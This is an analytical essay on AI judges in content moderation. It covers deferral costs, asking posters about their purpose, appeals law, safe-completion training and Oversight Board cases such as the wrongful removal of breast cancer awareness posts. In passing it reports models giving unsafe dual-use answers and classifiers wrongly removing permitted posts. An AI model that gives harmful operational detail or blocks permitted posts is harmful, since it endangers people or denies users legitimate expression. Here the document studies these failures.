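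The reported savings look larger than they are. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error, which they estimated from the business lost when customers leave. Their formula for the total is:

cost = *c*(error) × missed errors + [*c*(review) − *c*(error)] × caught errors + *c*(review) × unnecessary reviews

The formula already counts no harm from an error that a reviewer catches. It also subtracts the harm of that error, so it counts the benefit of each catch twice.

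When GPT-4o-mini judged the videos, trusting every answer cost $42 for 45 errors, so an error cost about 93 cents and a review about 60 cents. The system sent 80 videos to reviewers, which alone would cost about $48, yet the reported total is $22. The published figures imply that reviewers caught about 36 errors and missed about nine. Counting each error once brings the total to roughly $56, which is more than the $42 the platform would lose by trusting the model every time.

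On the texts, the same correction raises the total for GPT-4o-mini from $38 to about $123, just below the $127 for trusting everything. The meta-model is still much cheaper than the single signals, which sent over twice as many texts to reviewers. It is better at choosing cases for review, but reviewing them saves little at these prices. A review costs 64 percent as much as an error, so it pays for itself only if at least 64 percent of the cases sent to reviewers are errors. The same system could save a lot in the example with costs of 10, 20 and 3, where a review is cheap compared with a mistake.

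Codes 2 and 3 made up under 5 percent of the data, but the meta-model's costs rose when the researchers removed them, most visibly for two small Gemini models. This is evidence that a model is more likely to be wrong when it reports doubt. It doesn't establish that the reason the model gives for its doubt is correct.

Bachar and colleagues' labels for the two codes are also questionable. They call an inconclusive definition *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge can reduce, and inconclusive evidence *aleatoric* uncertainty, which usually means randomness that no further information can remove, as in a fair coin toss. The second term fits if the judge will only ever receive the picture, because training on more pictures of torsos would not reveal why someone posted this one. But the surgeon knows why, so the case might be settled by asking.

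The label affects where the case goes. If the uncertainty is irreducible, it makes sense to send the case to a senior reviewer, because someone has to make a difficult decision. If a caption is missing, the case should go to whoever can get it, which may be a junior reviewer with access to the account or the poster.

### The post while it waits

While a case waits for review, the platform still has to show or hide the post. Any harm continues if the post stays up, but if it comes down, a reporter's picture of a massacre may be old news by the time a reviewer restores it.

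To include this delay in the earlier example, suppose the harm of a wrong decision grows with the number of people it affects, and a share *w* of the post's expected views falls within the waiting time. At a 0.30 chance of violation, leaving the post up during the wait has a lower expected loss than taking it down. If the reviewer finds the missing fact in a share *q* of cases, the expected loss from deferring is 3 + 6[1 − *q*(1 − *w*)]. This is lower than the expected loss of 6 from leaving the post up without a review only if *q*(1 − *w*) is above one-half.

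A reviewer who can settle 80 percent of cases is therefore worth the fee if a quarter of the views have already happened, because 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6. If 40 percent have happened, the product falls to 0.48 and the review is no longer worth the fee. Posts often get much of their attention early, so a good reviewer with a long queue can be worth less than a mediocre one with a short queue.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) extends the theory to platforms where human reviewers have limited time and a backlog. Ordinary learning to defer assumes a fixed penalty for each deferral and an immediate human answer. The paper's algorithm balances three losses: mistakes by a classifier that learns only from the posts people have reviewed, the harm from posts that nobody reviews, and the harm from delay. The first loss is easy to overlook, but a judge that never sends surgical pictures to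 people won't learn that it gets them wrong.

A crowded queue also changes which cases the judge should send to review, because each new case delays the ones behind it. If congestion raises the effective penalty for a review from 3 to 6, the range in which the judge should defer shrinks from 0.15–0.70 to 0.30–0.40, and above about 6.7 the range disappears. Two platforms with the same policy, model and picture may then reasonably treat the picture differently because one has more reviewers.

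The review load can also jump when the language of posts changes but their meaning doesn't. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) built a hate-speech filter that allows a post, flags it or sends it to review. They set its two thresholds on ordinary English posts, then tested it on 3,017 posts in both English and a mixture of Tamil and English with the same meaning. The share sent to review rose from 13.8 percent for the English versions to 29.7 percent for the mixed ones, and the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose from 6.9 to 10.4 percent.

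A team that can review 200 of every 1,000 posts can keep up with the English ones, but with the mixed-language posts it would fall behind by about 97 cases in every 1,000. The study also tested sending a post to review whenever its English and mixed-language versions were treated differently. This reduced automatic errors but added more cases to the queue. The study used text and a single language pair, so the numbers won't carry over to images, but a platform that staffs its queue for typical posts could also fall behind when unusual ones arrive.

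Meta is handing much of its human review work to language models. If the remaining reviewers get only the hardest cases, the average case will take longer, and more cases will depend on facts the reviewer has to look for.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Under EU law, some of this human time must go to appeals. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to let users contest moderation decisions through an internal complaint system. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

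The rule applies only to complaints, so an AI judge may remove the torso picture on its own as long as a qualified person is involved if the poster complains. This gives a platform with few reviewers a reason to decide first and wait for appeals. If the judge removes 1,000 unexplained pictures and one poster in ten complains, the platform needs 100 human reviews instead of the 1,000 it would need if the judge deferred every picture. No person reviews the other 900 removals, although some of those posters had a good reason to post.

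Abstaining doesn't always avoid the rule either. Users can contest restrictions on a post's visibility as well as its removal, so a platform that hides a picture while waiting for a reviewer may have made a decision the poster can appeal, even though the AI judge has returned no verdict.

The wording also leaves open how much the person must know. A qualified employee who looks at the same uncaptioned picture and confirms the removal may satisfy the law, but has no more information than the uninformed reviewer in the table. An appeal is more useful than an ordinary review because the poster can explain the picture. A surgeon who writes that the wound is from an operation, and links to the case report, gives the reviewer the fact that the judge lacked. But the picture stays down at least until the surgeon notices the removal and complains.

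## The case for asking about purpose and origin

An appeal lets the surgeon explain the wound, but only after the picture has been taken down. The judge could instead ask first where the picture comes from and why the user is sharing it. The answer might supply a fact that neither a model nor a reviewer can learn by looking at the torso. But answering takes time, and many of the people asked will have done nothing wrong, so the judge needs a way to decide when asking is worthwhile.

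### What an answer is worth

A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change the verdict, and if that change prevents enough harm on average to repay the cost of asking. Decision theorists developed this idea in the 1960s under the name *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when a language model should question its user. The model starts with beliefs *b* about what the user wants, and *V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best action under those beliefs. Each possible answer *y* has a probability *p*(*y*) and would change the beliefs to *b*(*y*). Then:

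value of a question = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*(*y*)) − *V*(*b*)

The model scores each question as its value minus the burden of asking it, then outputs the question with the highest score. If no score is above zero, the model acts immediately.

According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the system's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the value of any later action. Even an answer that changes the judge's beliefs a lot can be worthless if it doesn't change the verdict. With the earlier costs of 10 for a wrong removal and 20 for wrongly leaving a post up, a judge that must decide would leave the post up both before and after an answer that lowers the chance of a violation from 0.30 to 0.05.

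Suppose the chance of a violation is 0.30, asking a question adds a loss of 1, and a truthful answer settles the case. Non-violators tell the truth, but a share *q* of violators falsely claim a good purpose. (Here *q* is no longer a reviewer's success rate.) The judge keeps every picture that comes with a good explanation, so its only mistakes are keeping the liars' pictures, which adds an expected loss of 0.30 × *q* × 20 = 6*q*. The total expected loss from asking is 1 + 6*q*.

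Deciding at once has a loss of 6, so asking is better when *q* is below five-sixths. Sending the image to an informed reviewer has a loss of 3, so asking is better than a review only when *q* is below one-third. On a platform without good reviewers, asking therefore remains useful even when lying is common.

However, asking helps in this example only when violators tell the truth. The judge would have left the picture up without asking, so the surgeon's explanation doesn't change the decision. Some people who posted the torso to mock the victim may admit it because they don't know the rule, but a platform can't count on that.

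The case for asking is stronger when the judge would otherwise remove the picture. If the chance of a violation is 0.50, immediate removal has an expected loss of 5, all from removing honest posters' pictures. Asking, and believing everyone who gives a good purpose, has an expected loss of 1 + 10*q*, where *q* is the share of violators who lie. This is lower than 5 when *q* is below 0.4. If more than half of violators lie, the judge should remove the picture even when the poster gives a good purpose, so asking is pointless. Meta removes unexplained nudity by default, so its honest posters have a lot to gain from being asked.

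### Two questions about the torso

The calculation assumes that one answer settles the case, but a question about purpose may leave the origin open, and the reverse. Suppose 100 unexplained torso pictures come from these people:

- 40 surgeons who are teaching colleagues
- 30 reporters who are documenting a massacre
- 15 photographers who are reporting a car crash that isn't newsworthy enough for an exception
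- 15 strangers who are mocking the massacre's victims

As before, 30 of the 100 pictures break the rules. Even if everyone tells the truth, the answer "to report the news" covers both the massacre and the crash, and the answer "from the massacre" covers both the reporters and the strangers. Either answer leaves the judge with 45 pictures, 15 of which break the rules, and giving them all the same verdict adds 3 to the average loss.

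| What the judge does | Average cost per picture |
|---|---|
| Leaves every picture up | 6 |
| Asks everyone about purpose only | 4 |
| Asks everyone about origin only | 4 |
| Asks everyone about purpose, then asks those who say "to report the news" about origin | 1.45 |

Compared with an informed reviewer at 3, the questions about purpose and origin are worth asking only together. A judge that checks the value of one question at a time could miss this.

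### How ClarifyDelphi learned to ask

Someone still has to think of the right question. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a model to do this for everyday moral situations. They built it around Delphi, an earlier model that rates a short description of an action as bad, okay or good. Training works like this:

1. **Default judgement:** Delphi rates the bare situation. For example, it is good to offer someone a cup of coffee.
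2. **Question:** a second model proposes a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
3. **Imagined answers:** a third model writes one answer that strengthens the default judgement ("a colleague") and one that weakens it ("a toddler"). A filter throws out answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
4. **New judgements:** another model merges each answer with the situation into a single sentence, and Delphi rates both sentences.
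5. **Reward:** the question earns more the further apart the two ratings are.

Delphi's rating is a set of three probabilities, for bad, okay and good. The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. "When did you offer it?" gets a small reward because most answers don't change the rating. For the torso, "Why are you sharing it?" would get a large one, because "to teach surgeons" and "to laugh at her" lead to opposite verdicts.

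For each of 6,425 situations, five crowd workers wrote the question they would ask a colleague who wanted advice. The question model learned first from these questions and then through reinforcement learning. After training, a real user answers the model's question and Delphi judges the situation again. The researchers stop after three rounds because later questions become repetitive.

The ClarifyDelphi paper tested its questions on 500 new situations. Crowd workers judged each situation, then tried to think of one answer to the question that would support their judgement and one that would flip it. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44 on whether they could think of both. The same question model without the reward scored 0.34, and a model that always asked a "why" question scored 0.37. Asking people for their reasons therefore works fairly well even without special training.

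Another system in the study wrote many questions for each situation and picked the one with the largest divergence. It flipped Delphi's judgement with 33 percent of the imagined answers, compared with 25 percent for ClarifyDelphi, but scored only 0.35 with people. A question that changes a model's verdict may not change a person's, so an AI judge that picks questions by their effect on its own verdict could make the same mistake.

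The reward also leaves out two parts of the value of information. One is how likely each answer is, so a question can earn a high reward because of an answer that almost nobody would give. The other is the burden of asking and the harm from a wrong verdict. ClarifyDelphi can therefore suggest a question, but not whether a judge should ask it.

When collecting their data, Pyatkin and colleagues told the crowd workers to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, because these can be leading. This matters more for moderation than it did for moral advice, because a stranger who is asked "Is this from a medical procedure?" can infer which answer will keep the picture up. That answer is harder to guess from "Where does this picture come from?"

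Dong and colleagues add the missing probabilities and costs. Their language model estimates how likely each possible intent is, simulates the replies to several closed questions, and updates its estimates after each simulated reply. It then computes the value of each question minus its cost. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In all four tasks the user benefits when the model gets the answer right, so the tests didn't measure how well the method works with people who have a reason to lie.

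Other later work covers parts of the same problem. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, gives a model credit for avoiding unwarranted assumptions about people's motives and for naming facts that would change its conclusion. *Proactive Service Agents* describes AQuA, a method for ambiguous questions about images that chooses between inferring the meaning, listing several possible answers and asking for clarification. Clarify-or-Answer similarly trains a model to choose between asking and answering.

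### Looking the fact up

Sometimes the judge can find the missing fact without contacting the poster. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that decides whether another model has answered a factual question correctly and searches the web before it abstains.

The judge first gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is low enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the judge try again. The system accepts the new verdict if the judge's uncertainty is below a second threshold. If not, the system abstains and flags the case for a person.

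Badshah and colleagues set the two thresholds together on cases with known answers, using an upper limit on the error rate similar to the one in *Trust or Escalate*. Their proof covers any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Because they search through many pairs, they also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. In the main experiments, the average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, answering model and question collection.

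Searching let the judge answer far more often. With errors allowed in up to 20 percent of its verdicts, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged 7 percent of the answers to one set of questions without searching and 82 percent with searching. The increase was smaller, from 22 to 47 percent, when a larger model had written the answers. The search results also made judges less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases.

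The experiments cover only factual questions, and many of the answers are on the web. The origin of the torso picture might also be online, in a news report or a published case study, but this poster's reason for sharing it probably isn't. A search could show whether the picture came from the massacre or the car crash, but not whether the poster is the reporter or a stranger who copied the reporter's picture.

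Searching and asking can still work well together. In the example with 100 pictures, suppose a search carries a penalty of 0.2 and finds the origin of half the pictures in each group. Among the pictures it traces, the judge keeps the surgical ones, removes the crash ones, and asks about purpose only for those from the massacre, for an average penalty of 0.45. For the other half, it asks both questions as before, for an average penalty of 1.45. The two halves average 0.95, so adding the search brings the total to 1.15. Asking without a search gives 1.45 and makes more innocent people explain themselves.

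### Asking before or after removal

Meta already collects explanations from posters, mainly after it has removed their posts. The feature followed a 2021 Oversight Board decision about a cartoon of someone struggling to choose between two buttons. A Facebook user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labelled the buttons with two claims, that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians deserved it. Meta removed the post as hate speech. The Board overturned the removal because a majority thought the post condemned hatred or raised awareness of it, and recommended that Meta let people claim such an exception when they appeal. Meta launched the feature on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram in November 2023, according to its *Adding Context to User Appeals*. People can add context whatever policy Meta removed their post under, so the surgeon could use the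 feature too.

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) reports that in February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten added context. Of these, one in five said they had posted "to raise awareness" and one in three chose "it was a joke". That is at least 5.6 million explanations in a month, which shows that many posters are willing to answer.

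The value of asking depends on how many of these explanations led Meta to restore a post, which the figures don't show. Some of the answers may not help much. Meta allows satire that condemns hatred, but a joke can also attack its target, so "it was a joke" could describe either a permitted post or a violation. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits the feature with limiting the wrongful removal of satire and other permitted posts but has no newer count of explanations or restored posts.

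Meta also warns people before they post if its systems detect a likely violation, and they can then edit or delete the post, but it doesn't ask about their purpose. According to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), more than 100 million pieces of content triggered these warnings over 12 weeks in 2023, and people deleted their posts more than 20 percent of the time. The warnings averaged about 1.2 million a day, roughly five times the rate of the hate speech appeals in February 2024. Some of the people who deleted their posts may have had a good purpose but no way to state it, and Meta could ask for it when it warns them.

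Asking before removal has a large advantage for honest posters, because many people never appeal. At a 0.30 chance of violation, removing every picture gives a loss of 7, all of it from wrongful removals. If one honest poster in ten appeals, the loss is still 6.3, even if Meta restores those pictures immediately, never believes a liar and adds no loss by reviewing appeals. That is worse than leaving every picture up. The advantages of asking after removal are that the platform questions only people who care enough to appeal and that nobody sees the picture in the meantime.

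Meta's plan to use more AI in moderation could reduce the work of asking users to explain an image before judging it, because a language model can read an explanation in seconds. The Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) say in their response, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, that the plan could give users better explanations, but they don't discuss asking users for theirs.

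German law has allowed social networks to ask users about their posts before deciding whether to remove them. The Bundestag's *Network Enforcement Act* (2017) required large networks to remove manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful content generally within seven days. A network could take longer if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was false or on other facts, and it could let the user respond first. Google's *Transparency Report* lists asking the uploader as one reason a YouTube decision might take more than seven days. The Act thus allowed extra time in roughly those cases where the user's answer could change the decision.

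### Slow, silent and unreachable posters

Delay and silence can make a good question worthless. Suppose a share *r* of posters reply, whatever their purpose, and a share *w* of the picture's views happen while the judge waits. The picture stays up during the wait and also if no reply comes. At a 0.30 chance of violation, the expected cost is:

7 − 6*r*(1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)

If everyone replies instantly, this reduces to the earlier 1 + 6*q*. Asking is better than deciding at once only if *r*(1 − *q*)(1 − *w*) is above one-sixth. If half of posters reply (*r* = 0.5), half of violators lie (*q* = 0.5) and 40 percent of views happen during the wait (*w* = 0.4), the product is 0.15, so the platform shouldn't ask. Asking in the posting window avoids most of this problem, because the poster is still there and nobody else has seen the picture.

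Silence can also be evidence of a violation. If half of violators ignore the question but only a tenth of honest posters do, the chance that a silent poster is a violator rises from 0.30 to about 0.68. Removing the silent posters' pictures then does less harm on average than leaving them up. However, it wrongs honest posters who were asleep, offline or no longer using the account.

Under British defamation law, a website operator can keep a legal defence against a claim over a user's post if it follows a set procedure after a complaint. The UK government's *Guidance on Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 and Regulations* (2014) gives the poster five full days to respond after the day the operator notifies them. If the poster doesn't respond, the UK government's *The Defamation (Operators of Websites) Regulations 2013* (2013) require the operator to remove the statement within 48 hours to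 keep its defence.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' moderation decisions, rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the content in an eligible case, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The platform has the missing evidence and can choose to hand it over, which helps make this default fair. An AI judge has less reason to count silence against a poster who may never have seen the question or who doesn't know where the picture came from.

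Questions also burden people who have done nothing wrong. At a 0.30 chance of violation, 70 of every 100 people who receive the question are innocent. Some of them, such as nurses who teach wound care or members of a community who reclaim a slur, may be asked repeatedly. Dong and colleagues apply a penalty for each question, which could account for the poster's time. But a platform that uses the same small penalty for everyone would overlook the greater burden on people who are asked many times.

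Privacy is a more serious objection, because a truthful answer can reveal more than the picture did. A surgeon who links to a case report may help someone identify the patient, and a reporter who says who took a photograph may endanger that person. Someone who posts a photo of her own scar may have to disclose an illness. A platform can reduce the risk by offering a short list of purposes and not asking for documents or names, but the list also makes lying easier because it shows violators which answers are available. If the platform demands proof to catch liars, it will also collect more private information from honest people.

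## The case for a response that does not depend on intent

A judge can sometimes avoid asking questions by choosing a response that is acceptable whatever the poster's purpose. For example, if a surgeon and a reporter may both show a wound to adults behind a warning screen, the judge can apply the screen without finding out which of them posted the picture.

The judge needs a response that the policy accepts under every likely version of the missing facts. If a platform can only keep or remove a post, there is often no such response. Warning screens, age limits and reduced distribution give the judge more options.

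### Screens, age limits and reach

A judge can often apply a warning screen based on the picture alone. The video in the Nigerian church case had no caption at first. According to the Oversight Board, an automated classifier allowed it but added a screen because it probably showed violent deaths. That decision didn't depend on why anyone had posted it. Meta put the same kind of screen, with an age limit, on the restored videos in the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026).

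Reducing a post's reach is harder to justify. The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) concerned two videos, from India and Brazil, that users had shared to raise awareness of sexual harassment. The Board accepted a warning screen and an age limit for both, but objected that Meta's "Mark as Sensitive" screen also stops the platform from recommending a post, which defeats the users' purpose. Board member Nighat Dad adds in *Sexual Violence Awareness-Raising Posts Should Not Be Buried* that users can't appeal this loss of reach and may not know about it. Reducing reach can therefore leave the poster with fewer rights than removal would, even though it seems milder.

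In the Nigerian case, however, the Board saw the loss of reach as a reason for the screen, because the victims' faces were visible and fewer views protected their privacy. The women in the bus videos were not identifiable, so fewer views did little to protect them and made it harder to reach the public.

Whether a middle measure helps depends on which views it prevents. With the earlier losses of 10 for a wrong removal and 20 for wrongly leaving a post up, and a 0.30 chance of violation, the expected loss is 7 for removing the post and 6 for leaving it up. If the platform halves the post's audience, and this halves both the harm and the benefit, the expected loss is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5. Cutting reach evenly is a mixture of keeping and removing the post, so it never has a lower expected loss than the better of the two.

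A middle measure is useful if the share of the harm it prevents is larger than the share of the benefit it loses. If it prevents half the harm but loses only a tenth of the benefit, the expected loss falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7. An adults-only screen can do this when the harm falls on viewers, because it keeps out children and people who don't want to see a wound, while surgeons can click through. It helps much less when the harm falls on the person in the picture, because people who want to laugh at her can click through too.

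### How safe-completion training works

A chat model has more options than a platform because it writes the content itself and can leave part of it out. If a user uploads the torso picture and asks how to treat the wound, the model can advise covering it and getting emergency care. That answer is acceptable whether the user is a patient, a nurse or a film make-up artist.

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this fails when the intent is unclear. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details in reply to a question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

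Their alternative, *safe-completion training*, judges what the model writes. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards its responses using two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*):

reward = *h* × *s*

The reward is a response's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A severe policy violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is, while a minor violation only lowers the reward. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer. Suppose a full answer to an ambiguous request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer scores 0.6 and 1.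 The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer.

The safety grader is an AI judge, and it can usually reach a verdict without knowing what the user wanted. Intent still matters when the user states it. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse someone who says they plan to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

To evaluate the method, Yuan and colleagues used a separate grader to sort about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts by intent:

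- **Benign:** the request is clearly harmless.
- **Dual-use:** the intent is unclear, and the answer could serve a good or a harmful purpose.
- **Malicious:** the user states or strongly implies a harmful purpose.

The grader had only the prompt, so these labels describe how a request looks and not what the user meant to do.

The best-controlled comparison was between two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on other prompts. Its safe responses were also slightly more helpful on dual-use prompts and, on a scale from 1 to 4, more than one point more helpful on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts, but the two models differ in many other ways.

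Human reviewers who didn't have OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. The main gain was in helpfulness, where they favoured the safe-completion response in 53 percent of comparisons and the other in 30 percent.

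It is less clear that this carries over to images. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) asked 18 models to describe images containing written harmful instructions. A good response would describe the image and warn about the text without passing on the dangerous details. The best model, GPT-5 Nano, did this 12.9 percent of the time, and the full GPT-5 did it 2.2 percent of the time. But these were pictures of text, and repeating words the user already has may do little harm, so the result is weak evidence about photographs.

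### Safety across matched requests

A model can be safe on average and still handle the same task badly when the purpose changes. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tests for this with 115 sets of matched prompts. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. For example, a set about phone tracking could include a question from someone who fears being tracked, one with no stated purpose, and one from someone who wants to follow an ex-partner.

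*Mean safety* is the share of responses that are safe, counted across all three versions. *Triplet safety* is the share of sets in which all three responses are safe. Suppose a model answers 100 sets and 30 of its 300 responses are unsafe, so its mean safety is 90 percent. Its triplet safety is 70 percent if the unsafe responses fall in 30 different sets, but 90 percent if they are all the responses in 10 sets. In the experiments, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

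Small changes in wording also sometimes changed whether a response was safe. Across the 20 models, an average of 53 percent of dual-use prompts received safe responses to all five wordings, 21 percent received only unsafe ones, and 25 percent received a mixture. When a model gives mixed responses, they still depend on how the request is phrased, even if its training was meant to make intent less important.

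Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the responses to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave:

| Kind of response | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer to the original request | 58 percent |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 19 percent |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52 percent |

General answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones. According to the researchers, this is because an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal how something works or where it is vulnerable. Answering a safer question instead reveals less of this information. In the phone-tracking example, the model could explain how to find a tracker on one's own phone and remove it.

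These figures don't prove that making an answer more general has no benefit. The models chose how to respond, and they may have chosen general answers for the riskiest requests. The harm scores are also least reliable on dual-use prompts, where the automated grader differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.17 on benign prompts and 0.21 on malicious ones.

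Some failures happened even though the model could identify the right approach. The researchers showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked how it should respond. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. Better detection of risky requests would therefore fix only some of the errors.

### What users think of partial answers

A limited answer also has to be acceptable to people with a good purpose. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people in the United States neutral requests, each with an assigned motive. One request was for classic jokes, and the motive was either to use them in a light-hearted book or to reuse them in a way that might offend people. Participants then rated a prepared response, which could be a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of related information, or a *partial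 answer* that gave general information without specifics.

People liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial answers came second, and they lowered positive ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations also improved ratings, especially for transparency.

The assigned motive had almost no effect on ratings by itself. Whether the response matched what the participant expected mattered much more. But participants assigned a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those assigned a benign one. Participants were playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to it, so real motives could have a larger effect.

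The ratings are good evidence that partial answers frustrate people less, but they don't measure safety. Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious. The study's partial answers also resemble the general answers that were often unsafe in OpenSafeIntent, although Zheng and colleagues screened those partial answers for harmful content.

Partial answers can also mislead. Those in the study were deliberately vague and didn't tell the user that anything was missing, so a nurse who received one about a wound might think it was complete. A model can avoid this by giving the safe information and stating what it has left out, but the study didn't test whether people would like that as much.

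### When no single response works

An adults-only warning screen would be enough for the torso picture if only the surgeon or the reporter were likely to have posted it. The screen protects people who might come across the wound by accident, and neither the surgeon nor the reporter needs children to see the picture.

But suppose the woman never agreed to publication. The screen protects viewers, but she is harmed when people view the image. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* makes a similar objection about an AI-generated sexualised video of a real person. Someone had reported the video as non-consensual, but Meta assessed it only as nudity and applied an age limit, which doesn't give the person shown any control over the video.

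In *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023), the Oversight Board noted that prisoners can't meaningfully consent to images of them being shared, and that sharing these images can cause severe harm even when the poster wants to condemn mistreatment. The Board still allowed the video behind a warning screen because the public interest in possible war crimes outweighed the risk to the prisoners. In a later case from Sudan, it found that a warning screen was not enough for a video of a captive that included support for the armed group holding him, and that Meta should have removed it.

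The torso picture shows no face, so most viewers couldn't identify the woman. This makes a screen easier to defend than it was for the prisoners, but a relative might still recognise her, or a commenter might name her.

The stranger who posts the picture to mock her is a harder case. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) overturned Meta's decision to leave up a photograph of a beaten woman with a caption mocking her. A screen would hide the injuries until someone clicked, but would do nothing about the mockery. A minority of the Board argued similarly in the Nigerian case that a screen would not spare survivors and relatives the distress of hashtags that seemed to make light of the killings.

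No single response works when one likely purpose justifies showing the picture and another requires removing it. The reporter needs the torso picture to stay up, while Meta's rules require the mocking stranger's post to come down. In a chat, too, there may be no response that suits every likely purpose. One of the instructions tested in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tells a model to give a safe version of an answer if one exists and otherwise to refuse.

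The judge could ignore the stranger if such posts were very rare, but knowing whether they are requires an estimate of who posts these pictures, and choosing a default required the same estimate. In the earlier example, 15 of every 100 posters were mocking the victims, which is too many to ignore.

A platform could try to create an acceptable response by changing the picture, as a chat model does by leaving out part of an answer. For example, the platform could offer to blur the woman's nipples. The picture would then expose less of her body, and the surgeon and the reporter could still use it to show the wound, but the stranger could still use it to mock her.

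## Which facts were missing in medical, war and art cases

The torso picture is hard to judge because nothing in the post explains it. In many real disputes, the poster had explained the picture and the platform still removed it. To find out what went wrong in a case, we can ask which fact would have settled it, whether the post already included that fact, and who else knew it.

### The Brazilian breast cancer post

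In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for "Pink October", a breast cancer campaign. The image had a Portuguese title about the signs of the disease and eight photographs of symptoms, each with a short description. Five showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook, now Meta, had trained a classifier to find nudity, and it removed the post.

Facebook's rules allowed nipples in posts that raise awareness of breast cancer, so the case depended on the post's purpose, which the user had written on the image. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2021), the classifier failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "Breast Cancer" at the top left. The evidence *e* was enough to decide the case without asking the user anything, but the classifier used only part of it. A reviewer who read Portuguese could have decided the case in seconds.

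The user appealed, but Facebook noticed its mistake only when the Board took up the case. Facebook restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended.

The Board recommended that Facebook get better at detecting text on images. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) describes the result. In July 2021 the company improved how Instagram uses text to identify a breast cancer context. Between 25 February and 27 March 2023, this change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more pieces of content that Meta would previously have removed.

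The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) reports another Meta figure, 1,000 pieces between 21 March and 18 April 2023. The two periods overlap by a week, so adding the figures could count some posts twice. The figures work out to about 81 and 34 posts a day, so either the number of such posts varies a lot from month to month or Meta counted them differently.

Both figures count posts that Meta deferred to a person, but they don't show how many of those the reviewers kept. Deferring should still work well here because a reviewer can find the missing fact by reading the image. In the earlier calculations, a review was worthwhile only if the reviewer could find the fact at least about half the time, and reviewers should find it much more often when the picture has a printed title.

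The errors continued after the fix. In October and November 2024, 15 users from 11 countries posted about breast cancer and Meta removed their posts. They fall into three groups:

- **Illustrations:** six posts had drawings of symptoms with visible nipples and invited readers to examine themselves.
- **Scars and tattoos:** five posts showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, with hashtags such as #mastectomy.
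- **Personal stories:** four posts showed nipples above captions about the person's own experience of cancer.

Meta restored all 15 posts after the Board raised them, and Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) confirms that the removals were errors. Again, the posts contained the fact the rule required, in a caption, a drawing or a scar.

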